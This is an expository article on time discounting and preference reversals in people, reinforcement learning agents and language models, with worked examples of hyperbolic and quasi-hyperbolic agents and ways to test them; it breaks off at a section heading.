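# Preference reversals and intertemporal choice in trained RL agents and language models

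## Discounting and what counts as a preference reversal

Intertemporal choice is choice between rewards that differ in size and in when they arrive. The usual test pairs a smaller-sooner reward with a larger-later one, and the textbook example is $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Someone may take the $100 today, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the field, reports that experimenters have found this pattern in both people and pigeons. Someone with both preferences would plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 once the thirty days had passed. Economists call this switch, from larger-later to smaller-sooner as both rewards come closer by the same amount of time, a preference reversal. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) quotes David Hume describing it in 1738: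 "A new inclination to the present good springs up." Psychologists use the same name for an unrelated effect that doesn't involve delay, in which people choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Researchers now run such tests on two kinds of artificial system. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from reward. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, determined by a reward function that its designer wrote. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer also chooses how much less, so discounting is part of the agent's specification.

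A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing, then tune with example answers and ratings to follow instructions. They don't write in a rule for weighing money against delay, so a tester must infer any impatience from the model's answers. For both RL agents and language models, "prefers" can mean "chooses, or would choose if offered", with no claim about what lies behind the choice.

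### Three ways to discount

A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay. A reward's present value is the reward times its weight, and the agent takes the option with the higher present value.

Under exponential discounting, a reward D days away has weight δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 (γ in reinforcement learning papers). Each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Paul Samuelson introduced this model to economics in 1937, although he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Frederick and colleagues attribute its later popularity largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

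Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by D days has weight 1/(1 + kD). The discount rate k, here per day, sets how steep the curve is, and a delay of 1/k days halves the reward's value. With k = 0.2, the value falls to a half after five days and a quarter after fifteen. Under exponential discounting with a five-day half-life, it would fall to an eighth after fifteen days.

The third form is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. The factor β reduces the weight on every delayed reward by the same proportion, and discounting is otherwise exponential. Economists call this present bias, meaning that immediate rewards get more weight than the agent's trade-offs between future dates imply. Laibson borrowed the formula from a 1968 model of altruism between generations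 and applied it to conflicts within one person, mostly because it keeps the main feature of the hyperbola and makes the algebra far easier.

### The $100 and $110 example

A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 110/1.2 = 91.7, so it takes the $100. With thirty days added to both delays, the values are 100/7 = 14.3 and 110/7.2 = 15.3, so it plans to wait for the $110. The preference reverses because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by a smaller proportion than the day before. The first day takes off a sixth, which is more than the 10% bonus makes up for, while the step from day 30 to day 31 takes off under 3%.

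| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 61.1 | $100 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | indifferent |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | $110 |
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |

The switching point has a formula. Let SS and LL be the two amounts, t the days until the smaller one arrives, and D now the gap between them. The agent is indifferent when

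SS/(1 + kt) = LL/(1 + k(t + D)).

Multiplying out gives SS + SS·kt + SS·kD = LL + LL·kt, and solving for t gives

t* = D·SS/(LL − SS) − 1/k.

In the example, t* = 1 × 100/10 − 1/0.2 = 10 − 5 = 5 days. The agent prefers the larger reward while the smaller one is more than five days away, then switches to the smaller one when it gets closer than that.

The formula also shows what a given pair of rewards can detect. For $100 against $110 a day later, the first term is ten days, so no hyperbolic discounter, however impatient, would choose the $100 when it is more than ten days away. For the same pair, t* is above zero only if k is above 0.1, so an agent with k = 0.05 waits for the $110 at every delay, even though it is also a hyperbolic discounter. That agent would reverse on $100 against $103 a day later, when the $100 is a little over thirteen days away. Finding no reversals on one pair of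 amounts is therefore fairly weak evidence about the shape of the discount curve.

An exponential discounter never switches, on any pair. Divide the value of the larger reward by the value of the smaller:

(LL·δ^(t + D))/(SS·δ^t) = (LL/SS)·δ^D.

Because t cancels out, an agent choosing between $100 and $110 always waits for the $110 if its δ is above about 0.909 and always takes the $100 if its δ is lower, no matter when it decides. Cohen and colleagues give this argument and its converse, that if an agent adds up discounted rewards using one fixed discount function, and its choices are always consistent over time, then that function must be exponential. The same theorem appears in reinforcement learning, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) traces one of its proofs to the economist Robert Strotz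 in 1955.

A beta-delta agent also switches, but at a different point. Set β = 0.75 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. While neither reward is immediate, β multiplies both, and the agent plans to wait because 82.5 exceeds 75. It switches to the $100 only when that reward becomes immediate, because β then no longer applies to it and the comparison is 100 against 82.5. A test with a three-day front-end delay (three days added to both options, so that neither is immediate) distinguishes the two agents. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 already prefers the $100 at that delay, while the beta-delta agent still prefers to wait.

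The proof that an exponential discounter never switches assumes that one discount function covers both rewards, but people tend to discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. In a 1981 study by Richard Thaler, respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, a continuously compounded yearly rate of 139%, but between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, a rate of 29%. Glautier and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, point out that an exponential model with a higher rate for the smaller reward can also produce reversals. Even a small gap in rates can be enough. If an agent discounts the $100 continuously at 13% a day and the $110 at 12%, it takes the $100 today (present values of 100 and 97.6) but plans to wait when both rewards are thirty days further off (2.0 and 2.7). A reversal therefore counts against a single exponential discount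 function but doesn't establish that the curve is a hyperbola.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In the example, the agent gives both answers on the same day, and nobody tests it again thirty days later. Frederick and colleagues concede in a footnote that all the studies they cite for reversals use this same-day design, and that researchers seemed simply to believe the switch would also happen over time. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates this belief into three properties, each of which requires two questions to get the same answer.

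| Property | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | On 1 March: $100 on 1 March or $110 on 2 March? | On 1 March: $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April? |
| Time invariance | On 1 March: $100 on 1 March or $110 on 2 March? | On 31 March: $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April? |
| Time consistency | On 1 March: $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April? | On 31 March: $100 on 31 March or $110 on 1 April? |

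Stationarity means that adding the same front-end delay to both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Time invariance means that the agent gives the same answer to "now or a day later?" on any date. Time consistency, the property that matters for plans, means that the agent still prefers what it planned when the planned moment comes. Any two of these properties imply the third because the table contains only three distinct questions.

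A questionnaire completed on a single day can test only stationarity. Researchers have to assume time invariance to infer from a violation of stationarity that people will break their plans.

The assumption can fail in either direction. Suppose a participant doesn't yet trust the experimenter. She takes $100 now over a larger payment in a week, but would wait the extra week if both payments were a month later, because an experimenter who is still paying by then is probably honest. A month later he is still paying and she waits as planned, so she has kept her plan despite violating stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds no intuitive appeal in stationarity, though he grants some to time consistency. The assumption fails in the other direction for an exponential discounter whose δ drops between March and April. Its choices satisfy stationarity on either date, but in April it abandons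 its March plan to wait.

Halevy checked how often this happens. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and a list of amounts paid a week later, once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it paid in four weeks. Four weeks later, they made the immediate choice again. Halevy compared the later amounts at which each student stopped taking the $100. If these had to match exactly, 48% of the 117 students were time-consistent, as were 42% of the 59 students in a second experiment. Allowing a difference of one line on the list, or $1, raises the figures to 60% and 56%.

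Stationarity only loosely predicted whether students stuck to their plans. Under exact matching in the main experiment, 15 students violated stationarity but stuck to their plans, and 25 gave stationary answers but later changed their plans. A one-day questionnaire would have misjudged those 40 people, about a third of the sample. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, got a similar result from 240 participants in rural Nigeria who divided vouchers between an earlier and a later date. Of these, 43.4% violated time consistency, but only 24.2% violated both time consistency and stationarity. Participants who violated time consistency alone had less access to informal credit and lost more wealth during the study than the others, which suggests that many of them had run short of money rather than given in to temptation.

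Language models avoid some of this difficulty. A model with fixed weights responds to an identical prompt the same way in March and in April, apart from random sampling. Time invariance is therefore almost automatic, and a failure of stationarity is stronger evidence of a preference reversal than it is in people. But this holds only for identical prompts. If the prompt on day 30 includes a record of day 0, such as the model's own earlier plan, it is a new prompt, and the model's answers from day 0 don't settle what it will do.

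### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

Skalse and Abate use a small example to show that an agent can handle inconsistent preferences in more than one way. The agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If it buys the membership, it can then exercise (−16) or go home (0). If it exercises, it gets the benefits (+30) on the next step. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1 per step, so the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

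At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. One step later, the −16 is immediate and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

A naive agent plans as if its later selves will follow the plan. It buys the gym membership and goes to the gym, then leaves without exercising. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choice and plans around it, so it doesn't buy the membership. A committed agent, which Skalse and Abate call "resolute", keeps the valuation it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three follow the ordinary optimal policy.

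All three agents have the same rewards and the same hyperbolic discount curve, but only the naive agent visibly abandons a plan. The sophisticated agent makes no plan that it would later break, and the committed agent keeps the plan it makes, so a test that looks only for broken plans would miss the discounting in both.

An agent can also show sophistication by giving up some reward in exchange for commitment. Suppose the gym agent is offered a contract that removes the option of going home after buying. The sophisticated agent should give up any amount below 1 for it, because at the start it values exercising at 1 more than staying away. An exponential discounter doesn't need the contract, and the naive agent wrongly believes that it doesn't either. Strotz, whom Laibson quotes, admitted to making a similar commitment by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though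 he could have used the interest.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that whether sophistication improves an agent's choices depends on the task. Suppose a chore takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and an agent counts immediate effort double. On Thursday the naive agent compares 2 for doing the chore now with 1.5 for Friday, and waits. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again, so it does the chore on Saturday, the worst outcome. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that waiting means Saturday, compares 2 with 2.25, and does the chore immediately. But if the deadline is Friday, both agents wait until then, because the sophisticated agent has the same bias and 1.5 still looks better than 2.

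The general results also favor neither type of agent in every case. If b is the factor by which the agent inflates immediate costs, a sophisticated agent never incurs more than b times the minimum cost, while a naive agent's cost can become exponentially worse as the task gets longer. When the aim is to collect rewards instead, the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while the sophisticated agent may get only an exponentially small share.

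### What people do

Nearly everything above was developed to explain human choices, but the human evidence fits the theory imperfectly. Implied discount rates do fall as the delay gets longer. In Thaler's study, the median responses were $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. This pattern looks hyperbolic, but part of it may come from comparing long intervals with short ones. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discount more over two years when asked separately about each of three eight-month pieces. The rates for the three pieces were about equal, with no sign of a decline over time.

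Predicting where a given person will reverse is hard. Glautier and colleagues tried to do this in a registered report, with the predictions and analysis fixed in advance. They asked each participant 160 questions to estimate discount rates for £820 and for £1,000, used the estimates to calculate delays at which that person should reverse, and then offered those choices. The 107 people in the final analysis made very few reversals. Most took the smaller reward both when it was immediate and when it was delayed, so they were more impatient than predicted from their earlier answers. One likely reason is that delays averaged about four months in the first round and about four and a half years in the second. The study also did not settle which discounting model is better, since the hyperbolic model predicted the new choices better for most individuals, while a one-rate exponential fitted the pooled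 data best.

The kind of reward also matters. Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards, with effort in between. An agent facing the textbook pair reverses only if β is below 100/110, or 0.909, ignoring δ over a single day. So an agent with the average β for money would wait for the $110 in both versions of the question, and one with the average β for non-monetary rewards would reverse. The size of the difference in β is uncertain. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, analyzed 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. Reward type explained more of the variation than anything else, but less after correction for selective reporting.

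Cohen and colleagues think there is a good reason for results with money to differ. A discount function is supposed to apply to consumption, and hardly anyone consumes a payment when it arrives. A person with savings or a credit card can take the $110 tomorrow and still buy dinner tonight, so the choice between the two payments reflects that person's finances more than their patience. Even so, more than 60% of the empirical papers they surveyed used money.

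## Building a reinforcement learning agent that can reverse its preferences

Nearly all reinforcement learning agents discount exponentially, so their preferences never reverse. This is largely for convenience, because exponential discounting lets an agent calculate a state's value from the immediate reward and its estimate of the next state's value. A hyperbolic agent can't use this shortcut. Researchers have found several ways to build hyperbolic agents without it, and these agents can behave quite differently even when they share a discount curve.

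### The Bellman equation

If an agent expects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, one per step, their exponentially discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is exactly the total that the agent will calculate one step later. So if V(s) is the value of the current state and V(s′) the value of the next one,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward on this step and E averages over chance. This is the Bellman equation.

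Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the equation into a learning rule. After each step, the agent compares V(s) with r + γV(s′) and moves V(s) slightly toward it. The difference between them is the TD error. Q-learning, a widely used version, does the same for Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Its target, given in *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making*, is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Q-learning therefore assumes that the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best.

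The Bellman equation also explains why the agent can't reverse its preferences. The agent looks ahead today using the same V(s′) that it will act on tomorrow, and multiplying two values by the same γ doesn't change which is larger.

Hyperbolic discounting breaks this link. With k = 1 per step, the total is

r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3 + … = r₀ + ½(r₁ + ⅔r₂ + …).

At the start, the agent weights r₂ two thirds as much as r₁, but one step later it weights r₂ only half as much. In the gym example, the rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit. At the start, the agent values the last two steps at −16 + ⅔ × 30 = 4. It halves this and subtracts 1 for buying, so the plan has a value of 1. At the gym, it values the same two steps at −16 + ½ × 30 = −1. A learner that put this −1 into the Bellman equation would get the wrong value for the plan. *General non-linear Bellman equations*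 (2019) describes the same limit, that the usual recursion can represent only exponentially discounted sums.

### Three policies for one discount curve

The designer of a hyperbolic agent must first decide what the agent should assume about its own later choices. Skalse and Abate formally define the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies (the resolute agent is the "committed" one in the gym example). Let d(t) be the discount function, h the history so far, and Vₙ(h, π) the value of following policy π after h when a reward t steps ahead gets weight d(t + n). Rewards are discounted from the present moment when n = 0, and from the start of the episode when n is the number of steps already taken.

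- A resolute policy has the highest possible Vₙ(h, π) after every history, with n equal to the length of h.
- A naive policy finds a plan with the highest V₀ after every history and takes that plan's first action. It repeats the search at the next step.
- A sophisticated policy takes the action with the highest value at n = 0, given that π itself will choose all the later actions.

At the gym, one step has passed, so the resolute agent uses the weights 1/2 and 1/3. It values exercising at −8 + 10 = 2, so it exercises. The other two agents restart the curve and value exercising at −1, so either would go home. Of those two, only the naive agent reaches the gym, because the sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy.

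Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all exist in any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. They also prove that naive and sophisticated policies can always be stationary, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. A resolute policy sometimes can't be, because the agent may reach the same state early in one episode and late in another, and the plan it made at the start may call for a different action each time.

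Ties can give an agent several sophisticated policies with different values. Suppose the benefit of exercise is 32 instead of 30. At the gym, exercising is now worth −16 + 16 = 0, the same as going home, so the agent can do either. At the start, though, it isn't indifferent to which it will do, because buying is worth about 1.7 if it will exercise and −1 if it won't. "Buy and exercise" and "stay away, and go home if ever at the gym" are therefore both sophisticated policies. A half-and-half mix of the two isn't sophisticated, because with an even chance of exercising, buying is worth 0.33 and staying away is a mistake. Two hyperbolic agents with the same rewards, the same discount curve and correct forecasts of themselves can therefore behave differently from the first step.

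### Averaging many exponential learners

A group of exponential learners with different discount rates can reverse its preference even though none of them would do so alone. For example, an agent might average the values of two learners, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9. Offered 100 now or 130 one step later, the first learner takes the 100 and the second waits, and neither changes its choice when both rewards are delayed equally. Their average values are 100 and 91, so the agent takes the 100. With ten steps added to both delays, the averages are about 17.5 and 20.4, so the agent plans to wait. At that delay the impatient learner's values are close to zero, and the average depends almost entirely on the patient learner.

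A suitable average over all rates between 0 and 1 gives an exact hyperbola. The weight on each rate is (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). At delay t, the average is

∫₀¹ (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1) · γ^t dγ = (1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(1/k + t − 1) dγ.

The integral of γ^(1/k + t − 1) is γ^(1/k + t)/(1/k + t), which is 1/(1/k + t) at the upper limit and 0 at the lower one. Multiplying by 1/k gives

1/(k(1/k + t)) = 1/(1 + kt).

With k = 1, every rate gets the same weight. With k = 0.2, the weight is 5γ⁴, which favors the patient rates.

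Fedus, Gelada and colleagues built a deep learning agent on this identity in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). One neural network processes the state, and a small output layer for each γ turns the result into Q-values. To approximate the integral, the agent multiplies each Q-value by its weight and by the gap to the next γ, then adds the results for each action. It takes the action with the highest total. The method also works for any other discount function that is a weighted average of exponentials.

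A finite set of rates has a most patient member, and this limits which reversals the agent can show. If the top rate is 0.99, a further 50 steps of delay always cost at least 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39% of a reward's value, however distant the reward already is. So the agent will never plan to wait 50 extra steps unless the larger reward is at least 1.65 times the smaller one. A true hyperbola has no such floor. Fedus and colleagues' configuration for Atari video games lists ten rates, a top rate of 0.99 and a hyperbolic exponent of 0.01. Cutting the integral off at 0.99 multiplies the hyperbola by 0.99^(1/k + t). With k = 0.01, an immediate reward then gets a weight of about 0.37 and a reward 100 steps away about 0.067, which is 18% as much. Under the true hyperbola it would be 50%. A tester who expects reversals from the formula 1/(1 + kt) could easily pick delays at which this agent has none. (On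 the Atari games, acting on the averaged values made no significant difference to scores.)

### What each learner assumes about the future

The derivation above averages discount weights. Values can be averaged in the same way only if every learner is valuing the same future behavior. Fedus and colleagues state their result for a single policy π shared by all the rates, and for such a policy it is correct. But they also write that the agent can compute the separate values "through standard Q-learning", and Q-learning at rate γ assumes the future actions that are best at that γ. The paper leaves unclear which future behavior the values refer to. Its test of the hyperbolic values can't resolve this, because the agent makes one choice and then follows a path to the end, so there are no later choices to forecast.

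In the gym example, the difference determines whether the agent buys. Suppose first that we calculate the value at every discount rate from what the whole agent will actually do. The whole agent goes home from the gym, so buying is worth −1 at every rate. The average is also −1, so the agent follows the sophisticated policy and stays away.

Now suppose that each rate assumes its own best future. Learners with γ above 8/15 expect to exercise, since 30γ is then more than 16, and the rest expect to go home. With k = 1 and equal weights, the average value of buying is

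−1 + ∫ γ(30γ − 16) dγ, from γ = 8/15 to γ = 1,

which is about 1.76. The agent buys the membership. At the gym, the average value of exercising is −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home.

The averaged agent behaves like the naive agent here, but it forecasts a value higher than the naive agent's forecast of 1, and no plan could achieve it. The patient learners' estimates assume that the agent will exercise, while the impatient learners' estimates assume that it will leave, so the average combines the benefits of two plans that the agent can't both follow. If the membership cost 2.5 instead of 1, the naive agent would not buy it, because its best plan would be worth −0.5. The averaged agent would still buy, at an estimated value of 0.26. It would also never pay to remove an option, because every learner's estimate assumes that the agent will use the option only when that is best. An averaged Q-learning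 agent can therefore make wasteful purchases that hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain, even with naive planning.

An older design avoids this problem. The neuroscientists Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish introduced it in 2009, in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, as a model of how animals might discount. It too runs many exponential learners in parallel and averages their values to choose an action. But each learner updates toward the value of the state the agent actually enters, rather than the state that learner would have chosen, so its forecasts take the agent's real choices into account.

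*A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010) tested this agent on a choice between two routes. After 100 steps, one route offered a choice between 10 units of reward 1 step later and 50 units 50 steps later, while the other offered only the 50 units. With 1,000 learners and k = 1, the agent favored the 10 units by 5.2 to 1 when it had the choice, but favored the route without that choice by 2.3 to 1. Every learner that preferred the 10 units also preferred to keep the choice open, so the agent's preference for commitment appeared only when the learners were averaged.

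The preference for commitment was also fragile. In a comparison with k = 5, cutting the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 removed it, although the two discount curves looked almost the same. The reason was again the highest discount rate among the learners, which had fallen from 0.999 to 0.99. When the researchers kept 100 learners but set the most patient one back to 0.999, the agent committed again.

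### Changing the update rule

Instead of running many learners, a designer can keep one and change how it discounts at each step. The obvious method, applying 1/(1 + kD) to each wait of length D, fails because discounting starts over each time the agent enters a new state. With k = 1, a single two-day wait reduces a reward to a third of its value, but two one-day waits in a row reduce it to a quarter. If every wait lasts one step, the agent discounts exponentially.

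William Alexander and Joshua Brown published a better rule in 2010. Suppose a reward R is D steps away, so that its value is V = R/(1 + kD). One step earlier, the value should be R/(1 + kD + k). Since 1 + kD equals R/V, this is

R/(R/V + k) = RV/(R + kV).

The delay no longer appears in the rule, so the agent can calculate each value from the next one, as in ordinary TD learning, provided that it knows R. For R = 110 and k = 0.2, the rule gives 91.7 one step before the reward and 78.6 two steps before, matching the hyperbola. In effect, the discount factor depends on the value. When the value is high relative to R, the reward is close, so another step of delay reduces the value sharply.

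Alexander and Brown's agent uses a running average of the reward per trial as R, but when the task includes a choice between two rewards, this average no longer matches the reward ahead. *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* gives a short proof that such an agent can't commit. If the agent prefers the smaller-sooner reward, it values a state that offers the choice more than a state that offers only the larger-later reward. If the discounting rule always gives higher values higher discounted values, then discounting both states over the same delay keeps them in the same order, so the agent prefers to keep the choice at any distance. The same argument applies to a front-end delay. As long as both options share one R, adding the same delay to both can't change which one the agent prefers. Its preference therefore never reverses, even though its discount curve for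 a single reward is exactly hyperbolic.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tried the start-over rule and an earlier average-reward model, and neither could commit. In their review of this work, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), they explain that a set of learners can commit because it stores more than one number per state. Two states can have the same average value even if one's value comes mostly from impatient learners and the other's from patient ones. A delay then reduces the first state's value much more than the second's.

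However, the proof depends on both options sharing the same R. If the agent used a separate R for each path, equal to the reward at its end, the rule would no longer be guaranteed to preserve the order of the two options. But the agent would then have to keep track of what lies ahead on each path.

Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, adapted the rule for agents that also receive negative rewards. The TD error becomes

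r + (1 − κV(s)/B)V(s′) − V(s),

where κ plays the role of k, and B is the average reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If V(s) and B had opposite signs, the factor in brackets would be greater than 1, and the agent would give a reward more weight the further away it was. Kobayashi therefore splits the signal into rewards and punishments, both counted as positive numbers, and learns a separate value for each.

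In 50 simulated runs per setting, this agent did better than an ordinary one with γ = 0.99 at balancing a pole on a cart, but worse at swinging up a two-part arm. Kobayashi did not test for preference reversals. Since B summarizes all recent rewards, it is the same for every option at a given moment. The ordering argument therefore rules out reversals between options that involve only rewards, even though the agent has "hyperbolic" in its name.

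### Planning with a clock that keeps running

A third approach keeps the recursion but makes it depend on time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats the discount function S(t) as the probability that a reward is still available after time t. The hazard rate α(t) is the rate at which the reward becomes unavailable at time t, given that it has lasted until then. This rate is constant under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting it is k/(1 + kt), which falls with time.

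A reasonable agent should believe this if the hazard is constant but unknown, because the longer the reward has lasted, the lower the hazard probably is. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an exponential distribution of beliefs about the hazard gives a discount function of exactly 1/(1 + kt). The calculation is the same as the average over rates above, with γ = e^(−hazard).

Schultheis and colleagues then derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation, called a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. In words, at the best available action,

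α(t) × value = reward rate + change in value due to time passing + expected change in value due to the state moving.

With a constant hazard, the time term disappears and the value depends only on the state. Otherwise, the value and the best action also depend on time. The method solves the equation by training a neural network on randomly sampled states and times until the two sides match as closely as possible. This requires a known model of how the environment changes, so the agent can't learn from experience alone.

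The agent also needs a discount curve that falls fast enough to keep total value finite. Under the ordinary hyperbola, a constant reward that never ends has infinite value, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Schultheis and colleagues avoid this by raising the hyperbola to a power greater than 1, whereas Skalse and Abate restrict most of their results to tasks that end.

Schultheis and colleagues report that this agent reverses its preferences, but in the opposite direction from usual. In one task, the agent spends its income early on and later switches to investing it. In another, it first collects a small reward nearby, then leaves for a larger one further away. At time t, the agent gives a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t), so the relative weights of any two future dates never change. In the gym example, when the agent gets to the gym, it gives the cost of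 exercise a weight of 1 and the benefit a weight of 2/3. Exercising is then worth 4, so it exercises. The agent is resolute, in that it keeps to its first plan, which already included becoming more patient.

The reversing agent differs in that it restarts its discount curve each time it chooses. Suppose an agent with k = 0.2 plans on day 0 to wait for $110 on day 31 instead of taking $100 on day 30. If it keeps measuring delay from day 0, then on day 30 it still prefers to wait, because the extra day reduces the reward's value by less than 3%. If it restarts the curve on day 30, the extra day reduces the value by a sixth, so it takes the $100.

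Schultheis and colleagues object that Fedus and colleagues' agent can't model reversals over time because its policy is static. They are right that such an agent can't change its action while the state stays the same. But the state often includes how close the reward is, as it does when the agent moves from the reception desk to the gym. The agent can then make a plan in one state and abandon it in the next, even with a static policy.

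### A policy that no later self wants to leave

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, aim directly at the sophisticated policy. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, who chooses one action and cares about the future as it looks from that step. A policy π is an equilibrium if, at every time t and in every state x,

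Q_t(x, π_t(x)) ≥ Q_t(x, u) for every action u,

where Q_t assumes that all later players follow π. No player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs.

A designer can find such a policy by working backward. The last player has no successors, so its best action is easy to identify. The player before it takes that action as given and chooses its own, and so on back to the start. In the gym example, the last player goes home because 0 is better than −1, and the first player then stays away for the same reason.

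The agent still needs values to work backward, and the ordinary Bellman equation gives the wrong ones. Lesmana and Pun add a correction term. The current player's value is the immediate reward plus the next player's value, minus how much more the next player values the later rewards than the current player does. In the plan to buy and exercise, the next player values exercising at −1, while the first player values it at −8 + 10 = 2. The difference is −3, so the first player's value is −1 + (−1) − (−3) = 1, which is correct. To calculate these corrections, the agent has to store how each player values each later reward, which quickly takes a lot of memory in long tasks.

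The standard way of improving a policy also fails, because it requires that improving the action in one state never makes the policy worse in another. Changing "exercise" to "go home" raises the value at the gym from −1 to 0 but lowers the value at the start from 1 to −1. Lesmana and Pun therefore count a change as an improvement only if it benefits the player who makes it, and they settle the later players' actions first. They prove that the resulting algorithm, backward policy iteration, ends at an equilibrium. They apply it to a portfolio problem in which the inconsistency comes from aversion to variance rather than discounting, though the theory covers both.

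Lesmana and Pun argue that a sophisticated agent is often preferable to a resolute one, because a resolute agent sticks to its plan even when the environment has drifted from what it expected, and because resolute plans are hard to compute. But judged from the start, the sophisticated agent in the gym example does worse because of its consistency, getting 0 where the resolute agent gets 1. Lesmana and Pun also note that nobody has established in what sense, if any, the policy produced by averaging Q-learners at many rates is optimal. The two forecasts in the gym example show why this is hard to answer without knowing how the learners were trained.

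### What a tester can observe

All agents in the table below have k = 1 and the same rewards. "Forecast" is the value the agent expects at the start from its chosen action, and "result" is the value of its actual behavior from the same viewpoint.

| Agent | At the start | At the gym | Forecast | Result | Pays to remove the option of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | 1 | −1 | No |
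| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 | 0 | Yes, up to 1 |
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 | 1 | No |
| Averaged Q-learners, each assuming its own best future | Buys | Goes home | 1.76 | −1 | No |

The naive agent is inconsistent, but its action in a given state need never change, because a stationary naive policy always exists. It buys every time it is at the desk and leaves every time it is at the gym. A resolute agent, which keeps its plan, may act differently in the same state at different times. Searching a log for changed actions could therefore miss the naive agent and flag the resolute one, even though the resolute agent is consistent.

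A tester can instead check whether the agent follows its own plan. Some agents produce an explicit sequence of intended actions, which the tester can compare with the actions the agent later chooses. If an agent only learns values, the tester can use its forecast in place of a plan. If the forecast for buying stays at 1 after thousands of episodes that were each worth −1, the agent is valuing a future that it never carries out. Early in training, such a gap means little, because the estimates may simply be wrong.

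The tester can also offer a commitment and see whether the agent gives up reward for it. This identifies the sophisticated agent, which never abandons a plan, but the offer has to come early enough. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's task, with 10 units after 1 step and 50 after 50, the agent prefers to commit under the hyperbolic formula only if it decides more than about ten steps before the choice. Closer than that, it prefers the 10 units and has no reason to commit. An agent that refuses a commitment just before the choice might well have accepted an earlier offer.

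A third sign is that the agent buys things it never uses. This does appear in a log, but the tester must know the rewards to interpret it, because an exponential agent that received a small positive reward for buying would also buy and go home every time, without reversing its preferences. The tester can't easily infer the rewards from the agent's behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment, even unlimited data on an agent's policy can leave its rewards too uncertain to determine what would be optimal under a different discount function. When outcomes are random, a sensible agent may also buy insurance that it rarely claims on. The sign is therefore clearest in a task without randomness, after training has finished, when the purchase has a known cost and is useful only for the plan that the agent abandons.

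A resolute agent shows none of these signs, although its discount curve is just as hyperbolic. To detect the curve, a tester has to start two new episodes, offer the same pair of rewards in both but add a front-end delay in only one, and compare the agent's choices.

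## What tests of hyperbolic agents have found

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a simulated planner followed its own plans. The agent did no learning and had the true rules of its environment, so mistaken beliefs could not explain its behavior.

### A planner that procrastinates forever

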